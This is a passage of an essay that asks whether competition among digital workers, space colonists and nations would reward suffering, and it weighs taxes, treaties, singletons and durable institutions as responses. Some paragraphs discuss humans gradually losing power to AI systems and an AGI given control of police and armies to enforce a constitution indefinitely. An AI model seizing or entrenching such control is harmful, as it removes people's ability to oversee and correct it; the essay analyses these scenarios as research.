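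Christiano's argument therefore works for aims that agents can postpone. Somebody who wants to create a trillion blissful people can wait until the competition is over. But a rule that nobody may ever suffer applies during the competition too. If suffering is useful, agents that keep the rule are at a disadvantage, and selection would work against the rule even among perfectly patient agents. If suffering isn't useful, patient abolitionists can compete on equal terms.

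Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good*, criticises Christiano's optimism about which values would win. Christiano expected the long-term preferences of humanity, after reflection, to be only modestly worse than his own. Crawford answers that fanatics can care about the distant future too. He models the competition with the replicator equation,

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f),$$

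where $x_i$ is a group's share of the population, $f_i$ is the rate at which it spreads, and $\bar f$ is the average rate. A group's share grows if it spreads faster than average.

In one of Christiano's examples, people who care about the long term and roughly share his values start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics start at 0.2% and spread at 1.8, while everyone else spreads at 1. The fanatics overtake Christiano's allies after five to six units of time. The allies' share rises to just over 20% and then falls as the fanatics take over.

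Crawford chose these rates for illustration, and he admits that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster all the time. Fanatical movements have often grown quickly in frightening times and might be more willing to seize power by force, but people who reason well and cooperate might have more influence than other groups of their size. He concludes that we should be deeply uncertain which groups will shape the future. That seems right, and it weakens Christiano's conclusion more than his argument about selection. If patient agents can compete equally well with any values, good values have no advantage either, and the outcome depends a lot on which agents are there at the start.

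Selection may also change agents' values before they plan well enough to resist it. *Shouldn't we expect that ultimately the only thing selected for is mostly caring about long run power?* describes useful values and long-term planning as substitutes. An agent can compete well because it directly wants what helps it spread, or because it works out that it needs those things for some other purpose. The post tentatively predicts that early AI systems will be roughly as short-sighted and inconsistent as humans, so selection would at first act more on their values and only later on how well they plan. The same should hold for emulations of ordinary people, since scanning wouldn't make them perfect planners. If they multiplied within a year or two, competition could change which desires and moods were common long before any of them were patient enough to resist.

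*On Evolved Values* allows that, in some circumstances, the agents that reproduce most may also happen to do best by some other standard that people care about. It adds that such circumstances may be hard to maintain, and that the values they support might drift even if the circumstances last.

### A race between colonists

Space travel might give competition a very long time to work. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled colonists who spread from one "oasis", such as a star, to another, grow a colony there and then launch seeds towards further oases. He assumes that colonists' values are diverse or can change, that colonies choose their own strategies, and that an empty oasis belongs to whoever gets there first.

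If a colony launches $N$ seeds, and it takes $A$ seeds for one to survive the journey, the colony has $G = N/A$ successful offspring. If $G$ is above 1 at the front of the expansion, some colonists there could launch earlier, with fewer seeds, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until $G$ falls to 1 and the front is moving as fast as any colonists can sustain. A colony there might launch a trillion seeds, of which only one succeeds.

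Under these conditions, selection also strongly favours tougher seeds. Hanson calculates that a trillion ordinary seeds are worth as much as a million that can penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that can penetrate twice as far again. His model predicts only how colonists behave, not what they feel, but it suggests that colonists who stopped to enjoy an oasis would fall behind those who used it up to travel faster.

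Carl Shulman argued that happy colonists would lose very little in a race to colonise space. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians like to turn star systems into large numbers of people with rich, happy lives, while the Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible. He thought the Eudaimonians should also expand at almost full speed, and start creating happy people only once they have reached the most distant galaxies they can.

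Until then, they only need to carry instructions for what to do afterwards. A probe that can cross space and build a colony already needs a vast store of information, and Shulman suggests that the instructions might add only a billionth to it. Because engines, fuel and shielding would weigh far more than the memory, the instructions might slow the probe by only a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind the Locusts by a hundredth of a light year, or less than four days at the speed of light. Random differences, such as a collision with a meteorite or a slightly longer route, would matter much more.

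Because the universe is expanding and more distant galaxies recede faster, colonists can reach only the galaxies within a few billion light years. The race ends before a handicap of a trillionth can add up. In an infinite universe with no such limit, even that handicap would eventually let the Locusts get far enough ahead to surround their rivals. As the empty places run out, there is also less reason to use resources for speed, so the Eudaimonians could devote the last oases entirely to happy lives.

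Hanson accepted that colonists who controlled much of the early front could end up with much of the space, provided they competed as hard as everyone else and stopped only when it was too late for others to catch up. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a person who has it. This is a good reply if the program copies exactly and the colonies it builds still follow the plan once they are established.

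Shulman's case is strong for happiness that colonists can postpone, but a hedonic floor for the builders themselves could slow them down much more. Suppose builders with a floor take a year longer at each stop, and the race covers 4 billion light years. If they stop every 10 light years, they make 400 million stops and finish 400 million years late. If they stop every 10 million light years, they make only 400 stops and finish 400 years late, a delay that luck could easily outweigh.

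The length of the journeys also determines how many generations selection can act over. *Space races* points out that Hanson's model has short journeys and many generations, whereas settlers who travel very long distances between stops go through only a few. If a type of colonist has 0.1% fewer successful offspring per generation than its rivals, its numbers relative to theirs fall by about a third after 400 generations, and it has practically disappeared after 400 million.

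One commenter worried that the probes might suffer too, and that one that ran out of energy might feel as if it were starving to death. If a trillion probes failed for each one that succeeded, and each failed probe suffered for an hour, each new colony would come with about 114 million years of suffering. Shulman thought that engines, fuel and shielding would leave little room for computation on a probe, and the commenter agreed that it would be on stand-by for most of the journey. Such a probe may not need feelings, since it has few decisions to make.

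Colonies might also have to spend most of their resources on defence. Shulman thought this could spoil very long-term plans, such as saving energy for trillions of years until computing takes less of it. But because stars are so far apart, he expected that a colony could at least use its resources quickly, before anyone could take them.

Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says the personalities that fill the frontier will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate. If they all agreed to leave some oases alone or to share them, they would gain less by burning resources for speed.

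### Rivals from elsewhere

Even a united humanity might face competitors it had no part in creating. Objection 32 on HedWeb, which Pearce credits to Tom Murcko, starts from the assumption that millions of other intelligent species exist. Some would then almost certainly be more advanced than humans and just as determined to get what they want. Murcko divides them into three categories:

- Category A has the same goals as Pearce and uses the same means.
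- Category B has the same goals but uses different means.
- Category C has different goals.

If Category A exists, it may not need human help to abolish suffering. Murcko thinks humans should probably trust the judgement of Category B too, even if it planned to eliminate life on Earth. He is virtually certain that Category C exists. In that case, the most advanced species will get its way, and anything people achieve on Earth will be local and temporary.

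Pearce's main reply is that there is no sign of these species. Astronomers have found no signals, artefacts or visitors. They have also found no civilisation that uses the energy of a whole galaxy, though they could in principle detect one. He tentatively concludes that no civilisation capable of space travel exists within a few billion light years. There may be many further away, but the accelerating expansion of the universe would keep them out of reach. He calls all this extremely speculative.

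The silence is weaker evidence than it seems, because astronomers see a galaxy a billion light years away as it was a billion years ago. If colonists left it at 99% of the speed of light, they would arrive only about 10 million years after the first light from their departure. So colonists could be on their way from many galaxies that still look empty. Hanson's model even allows a wave of colonists to have passed already, because it predicts large quiet regions behind the front, with unused resources and isolated places like Earth. But a wave that passed without touching Earth has done no harm here yet, and colonists that stay near the front would have little reason to come back.

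If rivals did arrive, abolitionists could lose to them without suffering returning. A species with different goals might have no feelings at all, or might have found its own way to live without pain. Pearce expects pleasure and pain to have evolved in animals on other planets much as they did on Earth, because together they guide behaviour efficiently, but he thinks advanced beings may have left their evolutionary origins behind. Murcko's objection therefore gives good reason to doubt that humans could protect a hedonic floor for ever, but little reason to think that whoever replaced them would suffer.

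## What could stop competition from rewarding suffering?

The laws an agent lives under affect which traits help it spread, and Bostrom proposes changing those laws. Agents that only work might otherwise outgrow eudaimonic agents, so a society could tax the first group and subsidise the second until it spreads at least as fast. Bostrom denies that this would prop up the weak, because how a society is organised partly determines who is strong in it.

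A government could treat suffering in the same way. Suppose that owners of workers who can suffer add 2% to their hardware each cycle, while owners of workers with a hedonic floor add 1%. If the government takes a fraction $t$ of the hardware that runs workers who can suffer, both types grow equally fast when

$$1.02\,(1-t) = 1.01, \quad \text{so} \quad t = 1 - \frac{1.01}{1.02} \approx 0.98\%.$$

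With a levy of 2%, the workers who can suffer would fall from half of the total to 1% in about 440 cycles.

The government can set a lower levy if it gives the hardware it collects to owners of workers with the floor. When each type of worker has half of the hardware, a levy of 0.49% is enough. When workers with the floor have only a tenth, about 0.1% is enough to keep this small blissful minority going, because many taxpayers then support few recipients.

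Ending suffering altogether is harder. Bostrom prefers a tax to a ban because a tax lets people keep using the efficient designs where they are most valuable. That suits his aim of keeping eudaimonic agents in existence, and he doesn't mind if other agents exist alongside them. But if half of all workers could suffer at the start, a levy of 0.98% would keep the share at half. An abolitionist would need a ban, or a levy so high that nobody found it worth paying. Bostrom also suggests banning the most dangerous types of agent.

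### Who would pay for happy workers?

People who want workers to be happy could spend their own money on it, without any tax. Bostrom gives three reasons why this might not be enough.

If property rights are imperfect, more productive agents could rob eudaimonic ones, openly or by getting governments to pass unfair laws. Eudaimonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they gain because they are less productive. Most of space is also still unowned, so whoever expands fastest could take it.

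Values may also drift. Suppose that in each generation 1% of the owners who insist on happy workers stop insisting, while 0.1% of the other owners start. Those who insist will eventually make up about 9% of all owners, even if both groups grow at the same rate.

Finally, the survival of happy minds and a world without suffering are both public goods, meaning that everyone who wants them benefits whether or not they helped to pay. Suppose each dollar spent on such a good is worth a hundredth of a cent to each of a million people. If everybody gave a dollar, each would get $100 of benefit. But somebody who gives a dollar alone gets back only a hundredth of a cent, so each person has a reason to leave it to the others. In a 2026 essay published with Forethought, a research organisation, Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor call moral public goods "a big deal for whether we get a good future". The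 problem is less serious among people who would pay to spare even one worker, since a single donation can do that.

### Rivals that don't pay the levy

A country that imposed the levy alone would grow more slowly than one that didn't. Bostrom argues that selection would then start again among countries. Those that gave up some productivity to protect eudaimonic agents would become marginal, disappear, or have to repeal their laws. If their leaders expected this, they might repeal the laws before any rival overtook them.

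He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no rivals. A singleton could be a world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a widely shared moral code that people reliably enforced. To keep control in space, it could give all its colonists a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on to their descendants. It could also wait to send them until it knew how to do this reliably.

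Bostrom considers whether eudaimonic agents could survive without a singleton, even in a general war over resources. Unlike animals that lose a competition for food, these agents could negotiate. If they could scan one another's minds and control their own motives, they might be able to join an alliance permanently and prove that they had done so. Rival coalitions would want more members, so some eudaimonic agents could demand permanent protection as a condition of joining. Those on the winning side would then be safe. Bostrom regards this as a wasteful and risky way to reach a singleton, since the victorious alliance would itself be a kind of singleton.

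### How big a handicap matters?

Bostrom's argument applies only to measures that lower a country's productivity. How quickly such a country would be in danger depends on how much productivity it loses, how many cycles there are, and how hard it is to conquer.

Suppose an attacker needs three times the defender's resources to win. A country that grows 1% less than its rival in each cycle falls to a third of the rival's size after about 110 cycles. If it grows 0.01% less, this takes about 11,000 cycles. That is longer than recorded history at one cycle a year, but about 30 years at one cycle a day.

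A country might make up for a small handicap with better courts or better science. But a rival could copy these and still refuse to adopt the floor, so the handicap would matter again if the competition lasted long enough. Bostrom's claim is therefore convincing if the handicap is large or the competition never ends, but much weaker if the handicap is tiny and the competition ends after a few thousand cycles, for example because defence becomes much easier.

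If agents with the floor compete just as well as agents without it, competition gives nobody a reason to abandon it. A country could require the floor by law without falling behind, so it wouldn't need a singleton to protect its own inhabitants. It would still need the law, because some people would create suffering out of cruelty or carelessness. The law wouldn't protect minds in other countries whose owners didn't care how they felt.

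Engineers could help as much as governments. If they found a pleasant substitute for pain that reduced the competitive handicap of not suffering from 1% to 0.01%, local laws against suffering could last about 100 times as long. Companies might underinvest in this research because the benefits would go mostly to workers, so it is a good candidate for a subsidy. One country could pay for it and publish the results, and its rivals would have little reason not to use them.

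Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a conclusion like Bostrom's about laws that limit the influence of AI systems. The more value such a law sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that reject it may end up with the most powerful economies. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps.

They also give a reason to doubt that governments would keep protecting anyone's welfare. Governments have needed citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and have had to treat them tolerably well to get their cooperation. If AI systems filled these roles, governments would have less reason to listen to citizens who wanted a law against suffering. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. If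 people noticed this loss and slowed AI progress, they might keep enough influence to pass such laws.

The number of rivals may matter too. Kulveit and colleagues quote an argument by Morgan MacInnes and others that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". The *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* reports that Liam Patell of GovAI, a research group, directly rebutted this, arguing that if there are only two states, there is an equilibrium in which they maintain their citizens' welfare. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, the result holds under certain conditions. If it is right, Bostrom goes too far in saying that only a singleton could succeed.

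A rule might hold more reliably between two rivals than among many. If each country has a 95% chance of keeping the rule, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is 90% with two countries but only 8% with 50.

### Can humanity choose its future?

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over territory. But early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers. Most people probably wouldn't have chosen this change, but in the Stone Age nobody could have organised the whole world to stop it.

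Assadi thinks an evolutionary future is hard to avoid without at least one of three things:

- a world government that bans practices that would otherwise give an advantage;
- strong coordination, in which separate powers agree not to use those practices;
- a strong defensive advantage, which lets each community ignore its competitors.

The Andaman Islands may be an example of a defensive advantage. The sea protected hunter-gatherers there from farmers until outsiders had good enough ships.

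If an evolutionary future is certain without any of the three, its probability is at least

$$P(\text{no government}) \times P(\text{no coordination} \mid \text{no government}) \times P(\text{no defensive advantage} \mid \text{neither}).$$

For example, someone might give a world government a 40% chance, coordination a 40% chance if there is no such government, and a defensive advantage a 30% chance if there is neither. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 25%. To get this below 1%, they would have to give each of the three a chance of nearly 80%. These figures assume that humanity doesn't die out or lose control to AI systems first.

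This is a good argument against being confident that humanity will choose its future, but it gives much less reason to expect suffering. Patient agents with any values might compete equally well, so competition might not force an unwanted future on anyone even if all three safeguards were missing. An unwanted future might also contain no suffering. If there is a 20% chance that suffering gives a lasting advantage, independent of the three safeguards, the 25% falls to 5%.

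Some people doubt that competition would destroy what we value. In the *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), Millidge points out that Malthusian competition produced human values. That is some reason to hope that kindness and cooperation would survive further competition. But the same competition also produced agony, so his point offers little comfort to people who want to abolish suffering.

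A world government could arise gradually. Assadi mentions Hanson's suggestion that national elites are merging into a global one, which might eventually govern the world. Very different countries already have similar rules on human cloning. But existing global bodies can rarely use force. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries develop nuclear power and withholds that help if it thinks they are building weapons.

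One country could also conquer the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. A similar acceleration might raise a country's share from 15% to 95%.

### Agreements between rivals

Communities sometimes solve such problems without government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey agreed to limit the number of licences. They divided the fishing area into numbered spots, drew lots for starting spots, and moved one spot along each day. They monitored and enforced these rules themselves.

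Frightened workers on a private server are much harder to find than a boat in the wrong place. Assadi takes the two main obstacles to agreement among rational rivals from research on war. The rivals may not know enough about each other, and they may be unable to commit to keeping a promise.

Deposits could help rivals keep their commitments. Suppose two countries agree not to run workers without a floor, and each puts down a deposit of 100 that it loses if inspectors catch it cheating. If frightened workers would earn a country an extra 30, cheating loses money on average when the chance of getting caught is above 30%. Assadi also mentions robots that rivals might build together to enforce a treaty.

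But one side might sabotage the inspection. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write nuclear inspection software that looked correct but wrongly confirmed that fake weapons were real. With such software, a country could get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real weapons. The winning program could approve an object containing very little fissile material.

A treaty on suffering would also be hard to enforce because there is no agreed way to measure how a digital mind feels. Inspectors could avoid some of this difficulty by approving particular designs in advance. Since computers can copy files exactly, inspectors could check whether a digital worker had started from an approved file. But workers change as they learn, so inspectors would also have to check them later. And if inspectors had mistakenly approved a design that suffered, every exact copy would pass.

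Agreement also depends on what the rivals want. Joe Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025) distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. One is an arms race, in which everyone would prefer to spend less on weapons, so an agreement could benefit all of them. The other is that some values are themselves a competitive handicap. If the most competitive strategy involves suffering, only rivals who object to suffering lose something by using it.

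Two owners who both hate frightening their workers are in something like an arms race, and a treaty against it would help them both. An indifferent owner would lose by signing unless somebody paid him. If frightened workers earn him 1 and a rival would give up 3 to spare them, a payment of 2 leaves both better off. But such payments would also give people a reason to threaten to create suffering. And some competitors may resemble the Locusts in Shulman's race. Carlsmith thinks they could not be brought to agree on a slower pace, because they want the fast pace.

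### Making a ban permanent

Even a successful ban might not last. Assadi notes that a world government lasting a million years would still have ruled for only a tiny part of the time Earth has left.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that AGI (AI that can do almost any human work) could make institutions far more durable. He imagines a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and have the goal of enforcing it, then gives the AGI control of the police and army, or makes police and military robots obey the constitution. The power stores copies of the AGI in many places in case some are destroyed. Whenever the AGI systems in use learn something new, the power reloads the original to check that their goals haven't changed. Two countries could enforce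 a treaty in a similar way if each could verify what the other's systems were designed to do.

A ruler wouldn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for 10 years and uses that time to make itself secure for the next 20, and then for the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government's risk of losing power were 10% in the first period and halved in each period after that, it would have about an 81% chance of ruling forever. If the risk instead stayed at 10% a decade, its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be about 1 in 38,000.

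A durable constitutional ban on suffering would be very valuable if it were the right ban, but legislators would have to decide which minds it covered. If they shared Pearce's view that digital computers can't feel anything, they might exempt every mind that ran on one. If that view is wrong, the constitution could protect a small number of biological people while allowing digital workers to suffer forever. A safer constitution would include a way for later generations to correct such mistakes, but making it easier to change would also make the ban easier to remove.

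Institutions could also last if territory were easy to defend. MacAskill suggests that whoever first claimed a star system might then keep it indefinitely. People who wanted a hedonic floor could have one without worrying about faster-growing neighbours. However, the same defences would protect a ruler who tortured his subjects. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him that war in space favours the defender.

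### The dangers of global control

A singleton that could abolish suffering could also impose it. MacAskill thinks the sort of people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and more likely than an average person to do something extremely bad with total power, such as torturing their enemies for entertainment. Such torture would bring suffering back even if suffering gave no competitive advantage. A hedonic floor would offer limited protection, because a dictator with the necessary technology could remove it from his enemies or create new victims without one.

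MacAskill expects that a dictator who could design the next generation would create people who approved of him, so his subjects might not resist. In a passage Assadi quotes, Bryan Caplan adds that the leaders of a global totalitarian state would have no outside world in which to see a better way of life. The state could stagnate without falling behind, and stagnation might even help it survive, since "avoid all change" is an easy rule to follow.

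These dangers could outweigh the benefits. Suppose that uncontrolled competition has a 20% chance of making 5% of all minds suffer. A singleton would prevent this, but has a 2% chance of falling to a ruler who makes half of all minds suffer. The expected share of minds that suffer is 1% either way. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so it would be reckless to build a singleton just because competition might reward suffering. Bostrom also cautions that a singleton might increase the risk of permanent global oppression, and says that whether to promote one now is a separate question.

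Assadi briefly reports a different objection by Hanson. A world government without competitors might decay with age, as organisms, companies, legal systems and software all seem to. Its inspectors might become lazy or corrupt, or it might eventually break up, which would restart competition. The government could reduce this risk by letting companies and regions compete in every way except by using suffering, but the body that enforced this ban could still decay.

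Assadi also doubts that people could do much about an evolutionary future. If competition determines history more than leaders do, leaders who try to change history's direction will probably fail. He suggests that agreements between separate powers may be a more promising aim than a world government. Such agreements would be harder to enforce, but if one country became cruel, its people could still flee to neighbouring countries.
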